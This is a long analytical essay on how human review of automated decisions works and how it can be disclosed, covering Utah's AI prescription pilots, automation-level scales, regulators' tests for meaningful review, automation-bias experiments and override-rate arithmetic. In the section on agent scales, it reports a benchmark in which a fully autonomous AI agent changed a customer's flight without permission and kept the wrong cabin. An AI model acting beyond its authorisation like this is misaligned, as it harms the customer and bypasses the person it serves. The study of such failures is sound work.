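For everyone else, software gathers and analyses the information in the same way throughout the pilot, and only the physicians' part changes. The table follows the company's own account, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

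| Phase of the pilot | What physicians do | Level for choosing and issuing a treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it. | 5 |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. | 7 |
| From then on | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect. | 8 for most cases, 9 for those the system has to flag |

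The first change matters most to the patient. At level 5, a physician who disagrees can stop the wrong cream from reaching the patient, while at level 7 the patient may already have been using it for a week. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey of how people work with AI agents, that feedback after a task has no effect on the completed task. This is a little too pessimistic for acne, because treatment goes on for months and a physician can still change it.

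In the last phase, a physician has about a one-in-ten chance of looking at the prescription of any given patient without side effects. The patient can message a physician at any time, but has less reason to if they assume a physician has already approved the treatment.

The first phase lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Before each new phase, the software must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The second phase could start as early as 2 November and the third as early as 28 December. A leaflet from 5 October stating that two physicians approve every prescription could be wrong for 48 of the pilot's 52 weeks.

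Delays can also make a description overstate the automation. Utah started an earlier pilot in January 2026, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the software would renew drugs in that class by itself. Under this plan, one system could be at level 5 for a rarely used drug and a higher level for a common one. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a different plan, with checks on the first 250 patients beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. In November, however, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request.

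The physicians' approval in that pilot seems to have been more than a formality. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, which means they disagreed with about one in eleven. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the true rate of disagreement could be quite different. Matt Pavelle of Doctronic said doctors were in the loop while "the AI is still doing all the work", which is a reasonable informal summary of a level 5 system.

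The level of automation for choosing an action doesn't describe the information available to the physician. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's software cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient seeking to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. A physician who approves the renewal using only the app's data doesn't have that reading either.

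Published accounts of the acne pilot differ slightly on how it was meant to work. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first phase, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third, while the company describes two physicians in the first phase and a monthly sample in the third. Sunil counts prescriptions instead of patients. The binding version is the safety protocol attached to the state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The parties can amend that protocol in writing.

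A patient would be better off with a line on the prescription itself, such as "Two physicians approved this on 14 October" or "No physician has checked this, and there is a one-in-ten chance that one will". The company would have to generate the line from its records each time so that it stayed correct when the pilot moved to a new phase.

### Utah's proposed classes

Utah is also considering general categories for medical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft law of 24 November that sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider reviews the case. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients and choose their treatment without meaningful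 review.

The draft defines meaningful review quite strictly. A provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or confirming only that the system ran does not count. Nor does letting an output go ahead unless the provider stops it (level 6 on the ten-level scale). Even approval in advance fails the test if the provider has too many outputs to review or too little time or information.

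By these definitions, the acne software is assistive for its first 100 patients if the physicians review properly. In its second phase, the software acts before the review and under a written protocol, which sounds directive, but a later check isn't meaningful review, so the system could also be integrated autonomous. This overlap seems worth fixing while the draft is open for comment.

It would also make hospitals answer six questions in writing about each tool, including which version is running, which class it belongs to, which patients it covers and when a clinician must review or overrule it. Asking for the version is a good idea because an update can change what the software does while the description stays the same. But the answers would describe the tool, so a patient couldn't tell from them whether anyone had checked their own prescription.

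### Scales for text and for AI agents

There are newer scales than the ten-level one. *Transparency in Language Generation* (Edwards, Perrone and Doyle, 2020) adapts the car industry's six levels of automation to computer-generated text. At level 0 a person writes everything. At level 1 software presents a fixed script, and at level 2 people and software produce the text together, for example when software fills slots in human-written templates. At level 3 software generates the text and a person mainly selects what to use. At level 4 the software needs no supervision within one kind of task, and at level 5 it needs none on any topic.

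Edwards and colleagues give an interview in *The Economist* as an example of an overstated level. The journalist Tom Standage wrote questions for GPT-2, an early language model, received several answers to each and picked the ones to print. The article gave the impression of more automation than that, and they put it at level 3. Organisations can evidently overstate the machine's part as well as the human's.

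In 2020, nobody had built a system at level 5, the top level in Edwards and colleagues' scale. Today's general chatbots roughly meet its requirements, since they handle both customer service and small talk without modification, so the level no longer distinguishes much between systems.

A scale for text also doesn't measure how much of the decision was automated. The cleaner's letter is at level 1 because it is a fixed script, although software made the whole decision. Another officer might decide a claim alone and have a chatbot draft the letter, which could be at level 3. A note that "AI helped write this letter" would then appear on the letter for the decision with more human involvement.

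*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level Human Agency Scale, which it credits to Shao and colleagues (2025). The scale measures human involvement, so its levels rise as automation falls. At A1 software completes the task alone, and at A2 it asks for human input only at key points. At A3 the software and a person work as equals, at A4 the person leads with the software's help, and at A5 the task depends on the person throughout. The approving office would be around A2.

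The different directions make a bare number risky:

| Scale | What level 5 means |
|---|---|
| Ten-level scale | Software acts once a person agrees. |
| Driving and text generation | Full automation |
| Human Agency Scale | A person is involved throughout. |

Wu and colleagues tested AI agents on the same tasks at different levels of human involvement. In one task, a customer wanted the cheapest flights for the following day. At A1 the agent asked nothing, kept the business-class cabin from the old booking and made the change without permission. At A3 it asked questions and chose the right cabin. At A4 it also succeeded, but took 50% more turns than at A3. Across six kinds of task, moving from A1 to A3 fixed up to 65.4% of the tasks that had failed, while further human involvement helped less and sometimes made results worse. These are best-case figures from a benchmark, and they can't be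 used to predict how a benefits officer would perform.

The customer in the flight example is both the human involved and the person affected. At the rent office, these are the officer and the cleaner, so a level describing the officer's involvement would again reveal little about the cleaner's part. Wu and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between three kinds of involvement: clarification, which supplies missing information; feedback, which corrects a result; and control, which allows or blocks an action. The approving officer has control, but the software never prompts the officer or the cleaner to clarify why the March earnings were so high, which might have prevented the refusal.

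### Scores that come before the human

Even an accurate profile can miss how much a score has decided before a person gets involved. The approving officer sees every application that scores below 30 and none that scores above it, so the score determines which mistakes the officer can catch. The officer also starts from a refusal that is ready to send. The EU's highest court dealt with a similar problem in its SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a credit score that lenders relied on heavily.

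A ranking can determine even more of the outcome. Brännström and colleagues note that changing the order of the steps in recruitment changes the evidence available at each step, so the final decision may have a completely different basis. In the municipality's existing process for jobs with many applicants, recruiters assessed candidates' self-recorded video interviews. Suppose a ranking tool came first, 300 people applied for five jobs, and recruiters had time to open only the top 20 files. Recruiters would decide on those 20 applicants with advice from the software, but the ranking alone would determine the outcome for the other 280.

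The employer in this process could truthfully tell every applicant, on a single web page, that "recruiters make all hiring decisions." An applicant ranked 212th would learn much more from being told their rank and that recruiters opened only the first 20 files.

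## What human reviewers do and what should be said about them

For an applicant, the value of knowing that recruiters make every hiring decision depends on when the recruiters look at a file and what they can do after opening it.

### Four forms of review

A reviewer can approve each decision before it takes effect, block decisions within a time limit, check a sample afterwards, or look only at decisions that someone appeals. In the rent office, these arrangements might work as follows.

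| Form of review | What the officer sees | What the officer may change | What the officer must justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Every recommended refusal, with the score, the form and the tax record | Can reverse a refusal before the letter goes out | Only a reversal |
| Time-limited veto | A queue of refusals that the software will send at 5 p.m. | Can stop a refusal if they reach it in time | Only a stop. Letting a refusal through doesn't even take a click. |
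| Sampling afterwards | One refusal in ten, after the letter has gone out | Can reopen a sampled case and report a pattern of errors | The errors found |
| Review on appeal | The files of people who appeal, plus whatever they send in | Can replace the decision | Either outcome, because the applicant expects an answer |

In the first two forms, an officer typically has to give reasons only for disagreeing with the software, though the city could arrange the details differently.

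With a veto, a refusal takes effect unless the officer objects, so the city can't tell from its records whether the officer considered it or nobody opened it. The deadline may also be too short. If the software produces a month's 83 refusals at noon and sends them at 5 p.m., the officer has five hours to do nearly 14 hours of work, at ten minutes a file. Some decisions take effect too fast for anyone to veto them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the examples of boarding a flight and getting into a gym.

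Sampling does more for future applicants than for current ones, because a reviewer who notices that late wages keep causing refusals can ask for a change to the rule. The EDPS suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. In the rent office, that might mean checking more scores just under 30, which would make the cleaner's 24 less likely to be checked than a 29.

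The order in which the officer sees the information also matters. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, warns that people fixate on the first piece of information they get. An officer who sees the 24 before reading the form may spend the next ten minutes finding reasons the claim is weak. The draft suggests having reviewers make some decisions before they see the software's answer, then comparing the two.

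### How regulators judge whether a review is meaningful

European and British data protection law has extra rules for solely automated decisions, so regulators have had to work out how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category. They agree that a reviewer needs at least the authority to change the outcome, the knowledge to judge it and the relevant information about the case.

The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who has no authority to change a computer's prediction that an inmate will reoffend or the parole decision that follows. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes a less obvious case, in which a manager can see that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained to the manager how to correct it.

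The AEPD treats time as a separate requirement. A reviewer checking 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute. The Dutch draft sets no minimum, since the right amount of time depends on the decision, but it lists questions for organisations, such as how many cases a reviewer handles a day and whether there is a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version, which came out that July and still calls for manageable workloads.

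Reviewers may also be under pressure not to disagree with a system. The AEPD mentions organisations that have invested in a system and don't want it questioned, or that penalise people who dispute its results. The EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), adds that reviewers need "fitting intentions", such as wanting the decisions to be fair. It cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A benefits officer whose manager worries about the budget might do the same.

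The ICO is strictest about which decisions need a review and when. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, has five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system and its limits
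- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these to every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks and reviews that happen only if a customer objects are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either.

By this test, the office with an approving officer could have meaningful human involvement. A veto would presumably qualify only for the files the officer opens, while sampling and review on appeal would not qualify. But the test classifies the original decision and doesn't rank the reviews by how much they help an applicant. The fifth criterion covers the data the decision was based on, which don't include the cleaner's payslips, so an approving officer could meet all five criteria without learning about the late wages. The Dutch draft is better on this point because, under it, reviewers should have room to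 consider facts that the software lacks and, where necessary, to contact the person about an odd or missing entry.

### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO has compared its view of meaningful involvement with practice in recruitment, speaking to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and picked who went through. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

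In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open each candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although a human clicks the button to reject the reds, the ICO classes those rejections as solely automated.

Two candidates for the same job can therefore get different kinds of decision. A manager has weighed up the successful candidate's answers, but the rejected candidate may have had only a score. The ICO wants employers either to involve a human meaningfully for every candidate or to accept that they are automating decisions and provide the safeguards the law requires.

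Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, and the ICO doesn't say how many candidates were affected. It cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. Some organisations may try to get around the law with nominal review, which exists on paper but hardly ever changes a decision. But most employers in the ICO's study seem to have believed that their managers were making the decisions.

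### What reviewers do when the software is wrong

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission), as an officer would by approving the cleaner's refusal, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore useful suggestions, often after seeing the software make a mistake.

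A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff handle wrong scores. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-protection hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault fed wrong values into the tool, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

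Hotline workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the rest. When the label was a mistake, they investigated 57%. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had picked the right ones.

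Unlike the officer at the rent office, these workers had information from the call itself, could look up the county's records directly, and had learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, though they couldn't test it. They also suggest that a neat explanation next to each score might have made workers less likely to check the original records.

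Meanwhile, governments were writing human review into their rules for algorithms. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools such as Allegheny County's. The policies took three approaches: restricting "solely" automated decisions, preserving human "discretion", or requiring "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look safer than they are. The Allegheny results are an exception to the first claim, but they come from one well-informed team.

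Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone, though a pair can fall short of its better member and still beat the weaker one. Combining them improved performance where people were better than the AI and worsened it where the AI was better. So before hiring an officer to check refusals, the city would want to know whether the officer can judge a claim better than the software can, which depends a good deal on whether the officer can see payslips.

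A human reviewer can make decisions worse. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients, with or without a recommendation from a machine-learning system. According to Barot's *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024), the clinicians did about equally well either way, and worse than the system alone. When the recommendation was wrong, those who saw it did worse than those who didn't. Barot also discusses a study by Gaube and colleagues (2021), in which doctors rated advice that seemed to come from either an AI or a human. Bad advice harmed their diagnoses regardless of its apparent source. Some apparent deference to computers may therefore be an effect of getting advice, from any source, before forming a view.

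### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly confirmed that automation bias exists, but also shows that it depends heavily on the set-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Requiring a two-page memo for every reversal would add that kind of effort for reviewers in the rent office and discourage them from correcting errors.

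*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. Participants switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. They had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may help explain why the rates are fairly low. The experiment did not cover errors of omission.

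The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial at another child-protection agency (N = 4,681), reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could also consult a risk score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

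The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them effort in reviewing a family's history, so they could focus more on recent changes. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combining people and software works when the people have something to add. However, the trial compared teams with and without the score, so it tested whether software helps people. The rent office needs to know whether people help software. Grimon and Mills had to use simulations to study that, because the law did not allow them to let the algorithm decide alone. In the simulations, the teams with the score probably did better than the score alone.

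Judges are a less reassuring example. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges with access to the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Some judges outperform such algorithms. But in sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and black defendants tended to get longer sentences as a result. A reviewer who often overrides the software is exercising their own judgment, but may be replacing the software's errors with their own.

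### One hundred wrong refusals

Suppose 100 of the rent office's 1,000 refusals are wrong. An officer reviews all 1,000 and reverses 50.

| | Refusal was wrong | Refusal was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer reverses it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Officer approves it | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The officer corrected 30 errors, missed 70 and made 20 new ones, so 90 remain even though a human reviewed every case. The review took 167 hours and reduced the number of errors by ten.

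The override rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, which is compatible with almost any quality of review. If all 50 reversals were correct, 50 of the original 100 errors would remain, and if all were mistaken, there would be 150 errors. An officer who reversed 50 refusals at random would on average correct 5 errors and introduce 45, leaving 140. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, so their override rate was also 5%. This may be because they are careless or because the system is usually right.

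The share of overrides that were correct, here 30 out of 50 or 60%, is more informative. A review reduces the total number of errors only if this share is above half. But the two kinds of error are not equally bad, since someone wrongly refused may lose their home, while a wrong award costs the city some money. If the city regards a wrong refusal as four times as bad as a wrong award, overrides do more good than harm as long as more than one in five is correct, so by that standard this officer is doing valuable work. (In general, if a wrong refusal is *w* times as bad, the threshold is 1 divided by 1 + *w*.)

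The cleaner has most reason to care about the 70 errors the officer missed. Before the review, there was a 10% chance that an applicant's refusal was a mistake. Among the 950 refusals the officer approved, the chance is about 7.4%. Being told that "an officer has approved this decision" should therefore hardly affect whether the cleaner appeals in this office, though they might take it as a sign that an appeal is hopeless.

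### What a useful disclosure would contain

The city could put the following on its website, with a link in each letter:

> Last year our software recommended 1,000 refusals. An officer checked each one before we sent it, usually for about four minutes, and reversed 50. A second team rechecked a selection of files, found that 30 of the 50 reversals were correct, and estimates that about 70 of the refusals we upheld were wrong. The officer can correct your recorded income, ask you for documents and award the benefit without a manager's approval.

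A description of human review should cover how often reviewers override the system, what share of those overrides are correct, which errors reviewers miss, how long they spend on each case and what authority they have. Overrides are easy to count, but judging whether they were correct and finding missed errors require someone to work out which decisions were wrong. Appeals are not a reliable way to do this, because many people with good cases never appeal.

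A second officer could recheck all 50 reversals and a random 100 of the 950 approved refusals without seeing what the first officer decided. The EDPS describes this kind of parallel review as a way to stop the first judgment from influencing the second. The second officer would find about seven wrong refusals among the 100 refusals, but could easily find four or eleven, so the estimate for all 950 could range from about 40 to 105. The city should publish this range with the estimate.

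Rechecking works for benefits decisions because the rules usually provide a right answer. Recruitment decisions are harder to check because nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues faced a similar problem and used the score the tool should have shown as the benchmark, but that mainly tests whether workers notice faulty data. An employer could at least report how often a second recruiter, reading the same answers without the score, reached a different conclusion.

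Average review times can be misleading. If an officer spends one minute on each of nine files and 91 minutes on the tenth, the mean is ten minutes, but the median, one minute, better reflects the time most applicants got. An overall override rate can also mislead, because it may combine very different rates for different groups. Suppose a hiring manager like the one in the ICO's case study has 60 green candidates and 180 red ones, rejects 12 of the greens and accepts none of the reds. The overall override rate is again 5%, but it is 20% for the greens and zero for the reds. Red candidates need to know the rate for reds, as does anyone checking whether the manager opens those files at all.

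The statement about authority should mention any extra steps a reviewer must take to overrule the system. In Allegheny County, workers could follow a mandatory label alone but needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They still did so often, but less confident staff might not. If the rent office had a similar rule, it would help an applicant to write a letter that the officer could show to the manager.

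### How publishing an override rate could backfire

The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends that organisations count overrides internally, as a starting point for further investigation. Publishing the count is riskier, because people will judge the organisation by it.

A local newspaper might report that the city's officer "rubber-stamps 95% of refusals". Suppose the city responds by setting a target of reversing 10% of refusals, and the officer, with no better information than before, picks another 50 at random to reverse. About 4 of these would be wrong refusals and 46 would be right ones. The city would look more careful, but its total errors would rise from 90 to roughly 133, which is more than the 100 the software would have made with no officer.

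There can also be pressure to override less, since a high override rate suggests that the city bought bad software. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and staff could change its result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The Dutch draft adds that a handbook told staff the system recorded every change, and that a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely changed anything. This monitoring was internal, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of publishing the rate, but a public figure could easily make managers even more nervous.

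Even without any pressure, a change in the override rate is hard to interpret. If the vendor fixed the problem with late wages and the number of wrong refusals fell from 100 to 40, a good officer would have fewer to reverse. The rate would drop, and a reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the officer had stopped trying.

Publishing the number of missed errors alongside the override rate would help, because an officer can't reduce that number much by reversing refusals at random. In the example with the 10% target, random reversals would lower it only from 70 to about 66, while the share of correct overrides would fall from 60% to about 34%. The city should also avoid making any of these figures a target. It could publish results for the whole office instead of for each officer, but that gives no protection in an office with only one officer.

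Another option is to test reviewers with planted errors. Airport security does this by projecting fictitious threats onto X-ray images of luggage and telling screeners at once whether they spotted them. The Dutch draft suggests a similar test for automated decisions, which it calls mystery shopping. If the city put 20 fictitious refusals with known mistakes in the queue and the officer caught six, it could estimate the catch rate at 30% without relying on how many real refusals the officer reverses. The planted mistakes would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, though. The Dutch regulator also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The city would do better to use the results to improve the officer's information and workload than to discipline the officer for missing the other 14.

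## What happens when the automation fails

Planting mistakes can test whether an officer notices an error in a single file, but it can't show whether hundreds of other files contain the same error or how the office would cope if the software stopped working.

### Four kinds of failure

The rent office's software could fail in several ways, and different people would be able to notice each.

| Failure | Example | Who can detect it | Who needs to know |
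|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output that nobody notices | The tax record lists someone else's wages under the applicant's name. | The applicant, if the letter states which earnings the software used | The applicant and the officer |
| Outage | The connection to the tax authority is down for two weeks. | Everyone in the office, almost at once | Applicants waiting for a decision or facing a deadline |
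| Case outside the system's range | An employer pays two months' wages at once. | A designer who plans for it, or an officer who sees payslips | The officer, before deciding |
| One error repeated across many people | The software treats every double payment as a rise in income. | Someone who can compare cases, such as an auditor, an ombudsman or a lawyer with several similar clients | Everyone affected, including people who never complained |

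The cleaner's refusal is an example of every failure in the table except the outage. The software had no way to recognise late wages, nobody noticed the misleading score, and colleagues with the same employer may have had the same result. Each of them would see only their own letter and could easily assume the refusal was a one-off.

Software can also do harm while working as its designers specified. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a catalogue of 38 accidents and other failures, describes a British chemical plant whose computer was programmed to leave all its controls unchanged and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. A gearbox ran low on oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer froze the controls as instructed, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air,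 although no component had failed. Similarly, the city's formula may be working as specified when it gives 24 for a month that includes two months' wages.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that common definitions are too narrow or too broad. It separates faults in the automation from failures of the wider system, such as a sensor supplying bad data, and from designs that don't fit what people can do. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes classifying failures by how the person and the machine interact instead of by visible symptoms. Either scheme could help an engineer fix the rent software, but an applicant mainly needs to know whether anyone is able to notice the problem.

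Gradual failures are particularly hard to notice. Tan et al. use the term "silent reliability degradation" for automation that gets worse without any signal, so the operator has to infer the change from scattered errors. If more local employers started paying late, the city's software would make more mistakes each month even though its code had not changed.

### Why reliable automation makes failure harder to handle

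An officer who has approved refusals for five years is often poorly placed to take over when the software fails. Bainbridge (1983) explains in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These include noticing that something has gone wrong and dealing with it, which are often the hardest parts of the job.

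Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may do the same. Yet operators usually take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge was also concerned that early automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have that chance.

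Situation awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no such preparation. A benefits officer can usually take an hour to catch up on one file, though noticing a pattern such as the late wages would take much longer.

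Complacency is a problem of attention. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can help, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An officer who must type the score into a log before approving a refusal could also copy it without thinking about it.

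Some complacency is also sensible. If one refusal in 1,000 were wrong, an officer spending ten minutes on each would need 167 hours to find it, assuming they recognised it. But an officer who stops checking while the error rate is 0.1% may not notice if it rises to 10%.

It is also hard for people to monitor a machine that is supposed to be better than they are. If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, the person cannot check its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. This is less of a problem at the rent office, where the officer could work out a claim with a calculator, but it would apply to a machine-learning score based on 200 variables.

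Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The rent officer could decide 20 applications a week from raw records, which would take a little over three hours and might also reveal the late wages. The best systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled.

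Most of this evidence comes from industrial plants and aircraft. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what might apply to office processes. They caution that the research mostly concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and they treat its application to offices as propositions to test. Loss of skill and knowledge seems likely to occur in offices too. The half-hour limit on watching a display probably applies less directly, because an officer opens one file after another instead of watching a dial continuously.

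### The lumberjack effect

Wickens's trade-off between better routine performance and worse failures is nicknamed the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning reexamined tested this effect. In it, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage or covered later stages as well.

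The experiments measured very different things, and few reported effect sizes, so the team calculated a rank correlation for each experiment and averaged the results. Jamieson and Skraaning later used the same kind of correlation.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
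| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance once people had to do the task themselves. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and two of the 12 experiments found a strong effect in the opposite direction. The correlations measure how consistently the outcomes changed, not by how much, so the city can't use them to estimate how many more mistakes its officers would make.

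The second row describes an outage, when the automation stops and a person takes over. The cleaner's problem is a wrong output, which the meta-analysis covers less directly. The team counted following bad advice, or missing a problem that the automation had failed to flag, as a sign of poor situation awareness, so the fourth row is more relevant to the cleaner.

The effect was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The correlation rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This would be a reason to give the rent officer the score and the records without a recommendation to refuse. However, the results for individual experiments suggest the −0.90 comes from only two of them. The team also found no safe middle level, because each increase in automation seemed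 to bring some additional risk.

### Whether it applies to experts

Most of those experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the idea on licensed nuclear crews. The crews did not perform worse during failures when they had more automation, and their situation awareness improved.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation itself had not failed. It guided crews through procedures for a pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve did not close, so it is hardly surprising that more guidance did no harm. They wanted a test of what crews do when the guidance disappears or gives a wrong instruction.

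Wickens and colleagues also questioned how Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness, which was by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a drop in performance, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison. The operators reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight.

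Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that they still doubted the model applied to complex work. The objection about the valve seems the strongest, and it matters for offices too. Software might help officers spot unusual claims but make them worse at spotting the software's own mistakes. The nuclear experiment mainly provides evidence about the first effect.

Laboratory experiments may also understate how often people miss rare errors, because they usually include several failures in one session and people tend to get better at detecting failures after the first. An officer who has never seen the software make a mistake is like a participant who has not yet seen a failure.

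### Whether a person or a machine should respond

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule compares the expected value of each. If a correct decision counts as zero cost, it comes down to calculating the following for both and choosing the lower:

expected cost = *p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

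Here *p* is the probability that a case involves a failure, before anyone checks it. The miss rate, *m*, is the probability of not responding to a failure, and the false alarm rate, *f*, is the probability of responding when nothing is wrong. *M* and *F* are the costs of one miss and one false alarm. Only *m* and *f* depend on who checks the case.

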